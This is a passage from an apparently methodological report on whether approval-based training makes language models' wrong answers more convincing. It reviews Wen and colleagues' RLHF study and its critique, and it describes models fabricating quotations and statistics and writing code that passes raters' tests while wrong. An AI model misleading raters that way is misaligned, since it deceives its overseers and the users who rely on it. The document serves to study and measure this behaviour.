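Wen and colleagues calculated the false approval rate only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. They sampled 200 of the 250 questions so that both versions were right on half and wrong on the other half, which leaves about 100 questions for each rate. If every judgement were independent, each rise in the table would have a margin of error of about 13 points. The rises of 18 to 24 points are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but their exact size is uncertain. The same starting model also had a false approval rate of 41.0% in one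 reading comparison and 46.7% in the other, probably because the two comparisons covered different questions.

The raters' behaviour suggests that less effort does not explain their additional mistakes. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes for both versions. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety.

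The error rate rose for most raters, not just a few gullible ones: 71% with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming. The average increase per rater was statistically significant in all three comparisons, though programming only just met the usual threshold (p = 0.049) and had only ten raters.

### How the wrong answers changed

On the reading task, the original model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more believable. For example, when asked what would follow from redirecting funds to open-access journals, both versions wrongly chose the option that publishers would gain money. The original reasoned loosely, while the trained version presented quotations full of economic statistics it had made up. A rater accepted the trained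 version's answer and gave the statistics as a reason.

The trained programming model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied more on running tests. Its wrong programs could pass all three to five of a rater's tests, while the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clearer structure let raters find the error. Wen and colleagues chose their examples as illustrations, so they don't show how often a worse program looked better.

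The team also tried to detect misleading programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Earlier researchers had used probing to detect flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it, with a score of 99.3% where guessing gives 50%. Probing did no better than chance on the models in this experiment, possibly because their internal activity contained no sign that their programs were wrong.

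### What the fixed problems rule out

Harder tasks can't explain these results, because both versions answered the same questions. A change of raters is also unlikely to explain them, given the random assignment and blinding.

The reading comparison is especially well controlled because each question had only two options. If both versions were wrong on a question, they had picked the same wrong option, so the rater saw the same passage, question and answer, and only the argument differed. A mistake in the answer key would have affected both versions alike.

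Comparing the two versions only on questions that both failed also avoids a problem from the earlier example, where a release's false approval rate rose merely because it eliminated obvious errors. This restriction can introduce its own selection bias, but that is less of a concern when the two versions are about equally accurate.

The trained model learned to argue better for its answers, but they were correct no more often than before. This is evidence against greater capability as the cause of its subtler errors, because a model that had become better at the task should also have answered more questions correctly.

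This argument is weaker for programming, where programs can be wrong to different degrees. A program that passes the two simplest tests but fails on large inputs is better than one that fails every test, even though both count as wrong. Some of the extra false approvals may therefore reflect partial progress. Even then, the model would have learned to be more convincing, since training rewarded programs that pass the kind of test raters write.

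### Training on true correctness

In an appendix, Wen and colleagues describe a further comparison that rewarded true correctness. The reading model earned a reward only for choosing the right option, and the programming model only for passing every test. Raters then judged answers to 160 of the 250 questions, chosen at random.

Correctness rose on both tasks, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false approval rate increased much less than it had under the rewards that imitated approval, so neither reinforcement learning in general nor the extra practice on these problems can explain most of the original rise.

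The programming half of this comparison is more informative than the reading half. After the model was trained on full correctness, raters of its programs were more confident, and their confidence matched the facts better. On the reading task, the reward didn't improve the model's arguments, which were generally unconvincing and led many raters to choose "unsure". Because "unsure" counts as a rejection, the model may have received few false approvals only because it argued badly. A fairer comparison would use a model that had learned to answer correctly and explain itself well, but the experiment didn't include one.

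### Missing text in the training

The conclusion that approval training taught persuasion instead of correctness assumes that the model could have learned to be correct. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that it mostly could not on the reading task. When they reran the experiment's code, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. The published starting model already chose B for 88.5% of questions.

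The code cut each passage to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to answer the questions, and it classified 86–88% of the examples as insufficient. This estimate comes from a single model, but GPT-4o answered at least 92% of the questions correctly when given the full passages.

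The reward models never saw the passage during reinforcement learning. They scored the model's argument given only the question and the two options, so they had no way to check it. The task-specific reward model had also learned from examples without passages. An invented quotation could therefore receive as high a reward as a real one.

The model was right about half the time before and after training, as it would be by guessing between two options. Training didn't make it more capable, so the argument against capability as the cause still holds within the experiment. But the result can't show that a model will neglect correctness in favour of persuasion when it has the information to pursue either.

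The programming task had milder faults. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the limit may have encouraged dense programs, which are harder for people to read. They would still be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result.

### The repaired version

Chandna and colleagues then repaired one of the three settings, the reading task with the general reward. They gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model. Because Llama 2 couldn't process such long texts, they replaced it with Llama 3.1. They also had the model reason before choosing an answer, and rewrote the prompts so that the reward model could distinguish real quotations from invented ones.

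Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% with training, whereas in the original it had fallen from about 52% to 50%. The reward also rose, so the results no longer showed what Chandna and colleagues call reward hacking, in which the reward goes up while correctness goes down.

The reanalysis changed several things at once, so the researchers also ran a version with the new model and prompts but with the passages cut and withheld as before. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which confirms that the missing text had kept the model from learning the task. But the reward hacking did not return. The researchers' summary attributes the hacking entirely to the missing text, but this test doesn't support that, because the new base model or the new prompts were apparently enough to remove the hacking.

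Their definition of reward hacking also covers less than the original finding. Raters can approve more wrong answers while correctness stays level, and two of the three original comparisons didn't depend on a fall in correctness. A training run that raises the reward while accuracy stays at chance could therefore still produce more convincing wrong answers.

The most important limit is that no people rated the repaired model's answers. It was still wrong more than a quarter of the time, and nobody knows whether those wrong answers had become more convincing. Higher accuracy doesn't settle this, because the gap between approval and correctness can narrow even when a model becomes far more persuasive when wrong. Suppose raters accept 70% of correct answers both before and after training, and their false approval rate rises from 47% to 70%, about as much as in the original experiment. With accuracy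 rising from 49% to 72%, the gap would fall from 9 points to −2.

Chandna and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is partial. Each run took eight high-end processors about three days, and they didn't have the computing budget to repair the other two settings or to separate the effects of the new model and prompts. They argue that reward hacking against the reward model is generally a precondition for misleading people, so removing it should also remove the effect on raters. That is plausible, but only a human study could confirm it.

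### The reply from the original team

Chandna and colleagues posted their findings on the forum LessWrong in December 2025, together with a reply from the original team. The team defends the missing information as part of the design. It says that people with little time can't check a long article against every argument, and that a reward model without the passage was meant to imitate their weak supervision. It adds that popular training software often cuts long texts and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this, even if the leading laboratories have it.

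The reply also argues that the deception was unintended, because nobody prompted the models to deceive, trained them on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. The rewards had flaws, but the models could mislead human raters only with tricks that worked on people as well as on the reward.

The answer on intention is reasonable. The team rewarded arguments that looked right rather than lies, and the tricks did carry over to people who had the passage in front of them. The answer on realism is less convincing, because a hurried rater can still look up a quotation, while these reward models had no text to check. Chandna and colleagues point out that judges without the full text had other help in the earlier research the design drew on, such as a tool that verified quotations.

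The reply describes the experiment as a model organism, a system that researchers build with known flaws to study them. The original article presented its training as a standard pipeline, contrasted it with studies that used "brittle rewards designed to be hacked", and didn't mention that the reward models lacked the passage. Readers had good reason to take the experiment as evidence about ordinary RLHF, but it is evidence about training with a badly informed reward.

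The later conference version of the reanalysis is firmer than the forum post, and argues that the faults in the training alone are enough to threaten the original conclusions. Both versions accept that optimising for human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, but the two sides did not agree on how strongly ordinary training acts on that incentive.

### Related studies from 2025

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the full design, in which people judge a model's answers to the same problems before and after approval training, and researchers check those answers against an answer key. Two studies from 2025 come close in different ways.

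*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. The share of responses that received the top satisfaction rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%. In a set of marketplace scenarios, four kinds of misleading language also became more common: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements). Both changes are in the same direction as in the earlier experiment, but a response can contain weasel words and still be correct, so the comparison doesn't show that evaluators mistook more wrong answers for right ones.

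In a study in *RLHS* (2025), people acted as buyers advised by an AI model. They decided whether to buy an item and rated their satisfaction. They then learned more about how the purchase had turned out, rated their satisfaction again, and chose whether to keep or return the item. Some of the models had been trained on immediate feedback and others on feedback given with hindsight.

The second rating is a more reliable check on the first, much as an answer key is a check on a rater's verdict. Comparing the two types of training on the same task also keeps the kind of problem constant. But the study measured satisfaction, regret and the value of purchases, so it can't provide a false approval rate to compare with the 65% and 70% on the reading task.

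### How much weight the results can bear

The faults that Chandna and colleagues found were in the training and don't invalidate the ratings. When people rated answers to the same questions without knowing which version had written them, they approved many more wrong answers from the trained models. So false approvals can rise by around 20 points with no change in the task mix and no gain in accuracy. An analyst who sees the gap widen across releases can't assume that harder problems are the cause.

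The 24-point rise on the reading task is very weak evidence of how large the effect is elsewhere, because it comes from a small model that was mostly guessing and was trained on a reward that couldn't detect a false quotation. The effect is probably smaller, and may be absent, when developers give their reward models the relevant text. Subtracting 24 points from the change between two commercial releases therefore wouldn't show how much the task mix contributed.

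The programming result is somewhat stronger evidence, since most of the problem descriptions were complete and the reward came from running the code. A developer that rewards programs for passing a few simple tests could plausibly get the same result. But with ten raters and a wide margin of error, the 18-point rise is better evidence of the direction of the change than of its size.

The experiment's design has held up better than its results. Fixed questions, blinded raters, a comparison limited to shared failures and a second model trained on true correctness would be just as useful with a sound training pipeline and a current model. An obvious next step would be to add human raters to the repaired reading task, to test whether approval training still makes wrong answers more convincing when the model can also learn to answer correctly.

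The reading experiment may be most relevant to work that nobody can check well. Its reward model lacked the passage, which is unrealistic for questions about a short story but resembles the problem developers face when neither their raters nor their reward models can tell whether a long proof or a research report is right. If newer releases train on more such work, harder tasks could widen the gap both because raters miss more errors and because the model learns from their mistaken approval.

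## How to hold difficulty fixed across releases

Having every release answer the same set of problems, called an anchor set, is the most reliable way to hold difficulty constant, provided that the same raters judge the old and new answers together. Changes in the task mix then can't affect the comparison. If releases have already answered different problems, analysts can adjust for difficulty statistically, but the result depends on how well they have measured difficulty.

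### Running the comparison

1. Choose the problems, and settle the answer key or tests before looking at any release's answers.
2. Collect an answer to each problem from every release, with the same instructions, tools and length limit. Saved answers will do for a release that is no longer available, if it answered the same problems under the same conditions.
3. Remove model names and other labels that reveal the source, but leave the wording alone, because raters respond to it.
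4. Divide the raters at random into as many groups as there are releases. With two releases, one group judges the older release's answers to a random half of the problems and the newer release's answers to the rest. The other group does the reverse.
5. Shuffle the answers for each rater, and give all raters the same time, pay, tools and instructions.
6. Calculate each release's correctness rate, approval–correctness gap, false approval rate and acceptance rate for correct answers. Estimate the margins of error by repeatedly resampling whole problems.

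Under this arrangement, no rater sees a problem twice. A rater who has already judged one answer may remember the solution, or notice that the next answer disagrees with it, and so catch an error they would have missed. Each rater also judges both releases about equally often, so an unusually lenient rater raises approval for both.

The anchor set should resemble the work the developer wants to draw conclusions about. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025), a reference chapter on educational testing, recommends shared questions that represent the full test and have a similar average difficulty. The traditional minimum is 20 questions or 20% of the test. That may be enough to compare large groups of students, but it is far too few questions to compare two releases' false approval rates.

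### Why stored ratings will not do

A developer could save money by reusing the ratings that the older release received when it came out. But raters' standards may have changed since then, and the change would look like a difference between the releases.

Liao, Wang and Cao (2019), in *Equating a Mixed-Format Test With and Without Constructed-Response Anchor Items*, measured such a change on a licensing exam for educators. They mixed the written answers of about 500 people from an earlier sitting with answers from a later one, and had the later scorers mark them all. Under the new marking, the earlier group's average total fell by 0.84 points on one version of the exam and rose by 0.72 on another. Written answers accounted for about 34 of the 114 points, so the scorers' standards had shifted by a little over 2% of the marks they controlled. A shift of that size in approval rates could create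 or hide the 2.2-point rise between the two releases in the earlier example.

No fixed correction would have worked for both versions, because the later scorers were stricter with average papers on one and more lenient with weak papers on the other.

Scoring standards don't always change enough to matter. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that essay scorers in another large testing programme became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The cumulative effect was less than one point on tests with score ranges of 432–582 points. Developers' raters may change more than exam scorers do, especially if they get new instructions or AI tools between releases.

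If rating all the old answers again is too expensive, a developer can re-rate a sample of them. Testing organisations call this trend scoring, and *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) describes it as common practice. The sample can follow the original distribution of scores, or it can include equal numbers from each score category and be reweighted afterwards. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (2022) warns that reweighting gives the right values on average but doesn't guarantee that the usual formulas for uncertainty still hold.

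Liao and colleagues also found that having one scorer re-mark the old papers gave nearly the same results as having two. It slightly distorted the results for the strongest and weakest candidates, because in the full procedure an expert stepped in when two scorers disagreed widely. A developer that uses an expert to settle such disagreements about new answers should do the same for old ones.

### METR's review of code changes

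METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026) used much of this design. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The automated tests served as the rater, and the maintainers' reviews served as the more reliable check.

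METR didn't tell the maintainers who had written each change. It also included 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. This time the maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided every model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

After this adjustment, the models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automated tests. The maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. They rejected some for poor code quality rather than for failing to fix the problem, so "correct" here means good enough to merge.

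Dividing by 0.68 fully corrects for the maintainers' mistakes only if they never accept a bad change. If they accepted 10% of bad changes, a raw acceptance rate of 34% would mean that about 41% of the model's changes were good, since (0.34 − 0.10) ÷ (0.68 − 0.10) is 0.41. Calibration therefore needs known-bad solutions as well as known-good ones. In a small check of this kind by METR, maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found valid changes for only one issue. But maintainers may find it harder to reject bad changes that pass the tests.

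The maintainers reviewed changes in waves. Each issue appeared at most once per wave, but a maintainer could see it again in a later one. METR tested whether this affected acceptance, using a regression that controlled for issue and model. Acceptance rose by 1.6 percentage points per wave, with a margin of error of about 7 points, so there was no sign of an order effect, but a sizeable one couldn't be ruled out. Showing each maintainer an issue only once would have avoided this uncertainty but required more maintainers.

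The study provides good evidence of a gap but only weak evidence that it widened. Scores based on the maintainers' reviews rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores based on the tests, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. For one of the three projects, scikit-learn, the trend went the other way. Even with a careful design, nearly 300 reviews were too few to establish a trend.

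### How many problems the comparison needs

The number of wrong answers limits the precision of the false approval rate. Suppose a developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50%, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of wrong answers it needs from each release is:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.45 × 0.55) + 0.84 × √(0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5)]² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 387

In this formula, 0.45 is the average of the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection. The developer needs about 390 independent wrong answers per release. Collecting that many takes about 970 problems if the release gets 40% of them wrong, and about 7,700 if it gets only 5% wrong.

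An anchor set can become too small as models improve. With 970 problems, a release with a 5% error rate makes only about 48 mistakes. If an older release made 390, a developer comparing the two could reliably detect a rise in the share of mistakes that raters approve only if it were at least about 21 percentage points. Adding harder problems would produce more mistakes, but every release, including the older ones, would have to answer them.

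The raters need to judge only some of the answers. The answer key identifies the wrong answers in advance, so a developer could give raters all 390 and an equal number of correct ones. The developer can then calculate the overall gap from the raters' error rates on wrong and correct answers and the release's true correctness rate. Raters who notice that half of the answers are wrong may become more suspicious, so the share of wrong answers they see should be the same for both releases.

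Collecting several answers to each problem adds less information than the number of answers suggests, because raters often miss the same kind of error each time. If each problem contributes four wrong answers and the correlation between verdicts on the same problem is 0.3, then 390 wrong answers provide as much information as about 205 independent ones (390 ÷ [1 + 3 × 0.3]). Marro, Yu and colleagues resample whole questions for this reason when they estimate the uncertainty in models' scores in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension* (2026).

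### Problems that both releases fail

One way to compare error subtlety is to keep only the problems that both releases get wrong. This worked reasonably well for Wen and colleagues, whose two model versions were almost equally accurate, but commercial releases often differ much more in accuracy.

Suppose the older release fails 400 of 1,000 problems, the newer one fails 200, and both fail 150. A comparison limited to those 150 leaves out 250 of the older release's mistakes and 50 of the newer one's. The older release got those 50 problems right. If the newer release has learned to argue convincingly for wrong answers to such problems, this comparison can't detect it.

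Faulty answer keys also have more influence when the comparison is limited to problems both releases fail, because two good releases will both be marked wrong on a problem whose key is wrong. Suppose both releases really fail 50 problems, and both answer another 20 correctly but the key marks them wrong. If raters approve 90% of the correct answers, and approve 40% of the earlier release's wrong answers and 50% of the later one's, the measured false approval rates will be 54% and 61%, a rise of 7 points instead of 10.

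A developer should therefore report the result for shared failures alongside a second result that uses every wrong answer and adjusts for difficulty. If the two disagree, the developer should look for the reason in the problems that only one release failed.

### Declined questions and leaked problems

If the older release declines 200 anchor problems and the newer one only 20, they have answered different sets of problems. Comparing only the problems that both answered fixes this, but leaves out those that the older release declined, which are probably harder than average. A developer can instead require an answer to every problem, then report the results separately for problems that a release would normally have declined. This may not be appropriate for problems declined for safety reasons.

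Anchor problems can also leak into the training data. Suppose a release would normally get 80% of the problems right, but has memorised enough answers to get 86%. If raters approve 40% of its wrong answers and 90% of its correct ones, the leak lowers the gap from 0 to −3 points. It can also change the false approval rate, because the remaining mistakes come from problems that did not leak, which may be harder or easier to check.

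Exams have a similar problem. Liao and colleagues note that candidates tend to remember essay questions, which gives later candidates an advantage when the questions are reused.

A private anchor set reduces the risk, but only if developers keep its ratings out of training. If raters' verdicts on the anchor answers enter the preference data, developers will be training the next release directly on what those raters approve for those problems. A developer can look for leaks by writing new problems of the same kind and checking whether a release does much worse on them than on the anchor set. It should replace some anchor problems regularly, while keeping enough old ones to compare one release with the next.

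### Adjusting when the problems differ

In ordinary use, raters rarely judge different releases on the same problems. The simplest adjustment is to sort the problems into groups of similar difficulty, calculate the gap in each group, and weight the groups by the same task mix for every release.

Applying a standard mix of 60% easy and 40% hard problems to the gaps in the earlier example of two releases gives:

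- 0.6 × 2.0 + 0.4 × 30.5 = 13.4 points for the older release
- 0.6 × (−1.5) + 0.4 × 17.5 = 6.1 points for the newer release

The fall of 7.3 points matches the within-group part of the Kitagawa decomposition, because 60:40 is the average of the two releases' mixes.

Adjusting the false approval rate for difficulty requires a standard mix of wrong answers rather than a standard mix of problems. If each group supplies half of the wrong answers in that mix, both releases in the example have an adjusted rate of 40%, and the apparent rise disappears.

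Reweighting makes the results less precise. The older release answered 800 easy problems and 200 hard ones. To match a mix with 60% hard problems, each answer to a hard problem has to count six times as much as each answer to an easy one, and the 1,000 answers then give about as much precision as 500 equally weighted ones. If the older release answered no problems in a group, reweighting can't make up for the missing answers, and the developer should limit the comparison to the groups that both releases answered.

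Regression can adjust for difficulty without dividing problems into a few broad groups. For wrong answers only, an analyst could fit this model:

log-odds of approval = rater's leniency + β × checking difficulty + γ × newer release

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of approval to the chance of rejection. The last variable is 1 for the newer release and 0 for the older one, so γ is the difference in log-odds between releases at the same difficulty and with the same rater. A rise in the chance of approval from 40% to 50% corresponds to a γ of about 0.41. A second regression on correct answers shows whether raters have become more or less likely to approve them.

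An analyst should check whether the difference between releases is larger on problems that are hard to check, since a single γ would hide that. The regression shouldn't include features such as an answer's length or confident tone, because training may have raised approval by changing them, and adjusting for them would remove part of the effect the analyst wants to measure. If the releases' problems hardly overlap in difficulty, the regression will still produce an estimate, but the estimate will depend mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

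### Linking two cohorts with shared items

Exam boards face a similar problem when candidates sit different versions of a test. If this year's candidates score higher, they may be better prepared, or the test may be easier. *A Comparison of Four Linear Equating Methods* (2013) explains how giving both cohorts a small set of the same questions can help distinguish these explanations. If this year's cohort does no better on the shared questions but much better on the rest, the new test was probably easier. Adjusting scores so they mean the same on both versions is called equating.

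Item response theory (IRT) is a family of models that describe each person's ability and each question's difficulty on one scale. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the probability of a correct response is:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is the person's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The probability of a correct answer is 50% when the two are equal, 73% when ability is one unit higher, and 88% when it is two units higher. Moses also describes versions that add a minimum probability for guessing and a measure of how sharply each question separates strong candidates from weak ones.

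The US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME, 2025) divides equating under item response theory (IRT) into choosing a design, placing the estimates on a common scale and equating the scores. The common scale is necessary because the probability of a correct answer depends only on the difference between ability (θ) and question difficulty (b), so if two cohorts' results are analysed separately, each scale has an arbitrary zero point. Comparing the difficulty estimates for the questions both cohorts answered shows how far apart the two zero points are.

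For the approval–correctness gap, raters can take the place of the candidates, and the test is whether they notice the error in a wrong answer. Here θ is a rater's skill at noticing errors and b is the checking difficulty. If two cohorts of raters judged different releases, having both also judge the same set of wrong answers with known errors can link the cohorts.

Suppose last year's raters caught 70% of these known errors and this year's raters catch 80%. If the errors are about equally hard to catch, the log-odds are 0.85 and 1.39, so this year's raters are 0.54 units more skilled. They also catch 60% of the newer release's errors, or log-odds of 0.41. Subtracting 0.54 gives −0.13, which means last year's raters would have caught about 47% of those errors. They would have approved about 53% of the newer release's wrong answers, compared with 40% for this year's raters.

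The adjustment assumes a single kind of skill is involved, and NCME notes that current IRT equating methods require this at least approximately. If a new group of raters were better at finding bugs but worse at spotting false medical claims, a developer would need separate links for programming and medicine.

The choice of statistical method also matters. *The biggest equating study in the world ever* compared 69 methods using data from 1,000 real exams, because researchers still disagree about which works best under which conditions. According to Moses, different methods give very similar results when the shared questions correlate strongly with the full test and the cohorts are alike. A developer gains more from choosing representative shared questions than from refining the statistical method.

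### Choosing a difficulty scale

All of these adjustments need a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the releases being compared. If an analyst labels problems as hard because the newer release failed them, all of that release's answers in the hard group will be wrong, and the gap between approval and correctness in that group will equal the release's false approval rate. The analyst could then mistake a change in the model for a change in the difficulty of the problems.

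The scale should also reflect checking difficulty, which a developer can measure directly:

1. For each problem, collect some correct reference answers and some with known errors, all from sources other than the releases under comparison.
2. Ask raters with the same background, time and tools as the main raters to judge them. They should not take part in the main comparison, because they will have seen the problems.
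3. Record how often they approve the flawed answers and how often they reject the correct ones.
4. Group the problems by these rates, and fix the groups before rating the releases.

The flawed answers should include mistakes that other models made naturally, because Roytburg and colleagues' results suggest that inserted errors can be easier to find. Ten judgements of flawed answers per problem give a score with a standard error of up to 16 percentage points, so sorting problems into broad difficulty groups is safer than ranking them exactly. Some differences in difficulty will remain within each group.

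Language models' ratings of how hard problems are agree only moderately with people's results, though they are easier to collect. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings from 21 models with students' results on medical, English and SAT questions. The average correlation was 0.28, where 1 would mean that a model ranked the questions in the same order as the students' results. The models agreed more with one another than with the students' results, so averaging many models would not remove the error.

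Newer models do somewhat better. *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) tested 12 models on questions from two medical licensing exams. Claude Opus 5's rankings came closest to the real results, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.49. The model also derived a guide to what makes questions hard from other questions and their results, but being given this guide did not improve its rankings.

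Models can also rank questions fairly well but misjudge how hard they are overall. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-3.5 recovered the order of difficulty with a correlation of 0.87, and another in which ten models underestimated the difficulty of a national test in Brazil. A developer that sorts problems by a model's difficulty ratings should therefore use the order of the ratings rather than fixed cut-offs, such as calling everything above 70 hard.

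Experts' difficulty ratings predict people's results much better than they predict models'. *How Hard is Math?* (Helzerman, Wilson and McLeman, 2026) studied 360 problems from the Putnam Competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates. Experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.80 with contestants' scores but almost none with the accuracy of six language models. All the problems were very hard and the models were fairly weak, which would make a relationship harder to find. Over a wider range of competition problems, *RIDE* (2025) found a moderate correlation of −0.52 between human-rated difficulty and models' accuracy.

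These comparisons all concern how hard tasks are to solve, and there is less evidence about how hard answers are to check. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), an analysis of research on automatic grading of short answers, found that disagreement between human graders on a question did not reliably predict how well language models graded it. A developer that uses both human and AI raters should therefore measure checking difficulty separately for each.

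## How to tell learned persuasion from the effects of capability

If raters approve a newer release's wrong answers more often than an older release's on the same problems, harder tasks can't be the reason. The newer release may be making subtler errors because it is more capable, or training that rewarded approval may have made it more convincing. Six tests can help separate these explanations. Two need checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), so normally only the developer can run them on a commercial model.

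| Test | Result if errors are only subtler | Result if the model has learned to convince |
|---|---|---|
| Train two copies of one checkpoint, rewarding approval in one and verified correctness in the other | Equally accurate copies have about the same false approval rate | The copy rewarded for approval has a higher rate |
| Compare checkpoints from one training run while correctness is flat | The false approval rate stays flat too | The rate keeps rising |
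| Rewrite both releases' answers in a uniform style | The newer release keeps its higher rate | The difference shrinks |
| Insert identical errors into both releases' answers | Raters miss the errors equally often | Raters miss more of them in the newer release's answers |
| Give raters more time or better tools | The difference shrinks as raters redo more of the work | The difference survives rereading but shrinks when raters can check without the model's explanation |
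| Use raters unlike those whose approval shaped the training | The rise is as large with new raters of equal skill | The rise is smaller with the new raters |

### Tests that need checkpoints

Training two copies of one checkpoint is the closest of the six to a controlled experiment, because the copies start with the same abilities and differ only in what earns a reward. Comparing one model before and after RLHF, as *Machine Bullshit* does, can't separate the effect of rewarding approval from the effect of further training. Wen and colleagues also trained a model on verified correctness, and its false approval rate rose much less. Comparing two copies can still mislead if they end up differing in accuracy or clarity.

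Comparing checkpoints from a single run is easier, since developers usually save them anyway. The comparison treats unchanged correctness as a sign that capability probably hasn't changed either, but a model can start failing different problems while its average stays the same. Suppose a checkpoint gets 300 of 1,000 problems wrong, half of them easy to check and half hard to check. If raters approve 20% of the wrong answers that are easy to check and 60% of those that are hard to check, the false approval rate is 40%. A later checkpoint solves 50 of the easily checked problems that the first one failed, but fails 50 hard-to-check problems that the first one solved. It still gets 300 wrong, but its false approval rate is 47%, even though raters judge each kind of error as they did before.

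A training run may also reward both rater approval and passing automatic checks. If false approvals then rise while correctness stays flat, the rise doesn't show which reward caused it.

### An example with two rewards

In this invented example, a checkpoint answers half of 1,000 problems correctly, and raters approve 40% of its wrong answers. The developer trains one copy on verified correctness and another on rater approval. Raters then approve 48% of the first copy's wrong answers and 60% of the second's.

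Approval training was followed by a rise of 20 points, but correctness training alone produced a rise of 8. The developer can credit the other 12 points to the approval reward if:

- both copies trained on the same problems for the same number of steps;
- they are about equally accurate, overall and on each kind of problem;
- their explanations are equally easy to follow;
- the same raters judged both without knowing which copy had written an answer;
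- the difference is too large to be chance.

The developer needs about 270 independent wrong answers from each copy for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 48% and 60%, by the earlier sample-size formula. It should also repeat the training, because the false approval rate can vary between runs with the same reward. If that variation has a standard deviation of 4 points, the difference between single runs with each reward has a standard deviation of about 5.7 points (4 × √2), and 12 points is only about twice that. Averaging three runs for each reward reduces the standard deviation of the difference to 3.3 points.

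A difference in correctness between the two trained copies would bias the result. Suppose the starting checkpoint's 500 wrong answers contain 200 obvious errors and 300 subtle ones, and raters approve 10% of the obvious errors and 60% of the subtle ones. Correctness training then removes 128 of the obvious errors and 72 of the subtle ones, while the approval-trained copy still gets half of the problems wrong.

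| | Starting checkpoint | Correctness-trained copy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 500 | 700 |
| Obvious errors | 200 | 72 |
| Subtle errors | 300 | 228 |
| Wrong answers approved | 200 | 144 |
| False approval rate | 40% | 48% |

The whole 8-point rise comes from removing errors, mostly obvious ones. The approval-trained copy made no such gain in accuracy, so it should be compared with a model that also gets half of the problems right but has had no approval training. That model's false approval rate would be about 40%, and the approval reward would account for about 20 points instead of 12. If the approval-trained copy were more accurate, 12 points would probably be an overestimate. A developer can reduce this bias by saving checkpoints throughout the correctness training and using the one whose accuracy matches the approval-trained copy's.

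Training only for correct answers can make solutions harder to follow, as Kirchner and colleagues found, and this biases the result in the opposite direction. Out of 100 wrong answers from the correctness-trained copy, raters might approve 48, reject 32 and be unsure about 20. If "unsure" counts as a rejection, the false approval rate is 48%. If unsure verdicts are excluded, it is 48 of 80, or 60%, the same as the approval-trained copy's rate if raters were never unsure about that copy's answers. The 12-point difference between the copies might then be due only to correctness training having made explanations unclear.

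A fall in the acceptance rate for correct answers is one warning sign, since unclear explanations make raters doubt those too. The developer could also train a third copy to be both correct and easy to check. If its false approval rate were close to 60%, the approval reward would explain little of the difference.

### Tests on finished answers

A separate model can rewrite all the answers in the same tone, layout and approximate length while keeping every step and every mistake. If the newer release gains approval through a confident tone or tidy formatting, its higher false approval rate should then fall. If the rate stays higher than the older release's, the newer release may be making subtler errors, but it may also have learned to use persuasive content. Rewriting would preserve, for example, the invented statistics that Wen and colleagues found in some of their model's arguments.

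The rewriting model might also correct a mistake or add one, so an expert should compare a sample of answers before and after rewriting. A rewriter trained to make solutions easier to check, like the one in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, would help raters too much here, because it could expose errors in both releases' answers and shrink the difference between the releases, whatever its cause.

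Fixing message length can remove substance along with style. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI systems shifted people's political views by 4.1 points more on a 100-point scale than elite debaters who had practised against them. The advantage disappeared when the AI had to roughly match the debaters' message length and writing speed. But this cut its average message from about 294 words to about 51, which left much less room for facts.

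To avoid comparing different mistakes, an analyst can take problems that both releases solved correctly and insert the same error into both answers, for example by changing a sign in an equation and carrying the result through to the end. If raters miss the error more often in the newer release's answers, some other difference between the answers must be responsible. Approval training may have caused that difference, but correctness training could also have made the newer answers harder to follow.

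Finding no difference is weak evidence against learned persuasion. An answer that was originally correct may contain none of the selective quotation or invented evidence that a model uses to defend a wrong one. The inserted error may also be easier to spot in one release's answers, especially if those answers usually end by checking the result.

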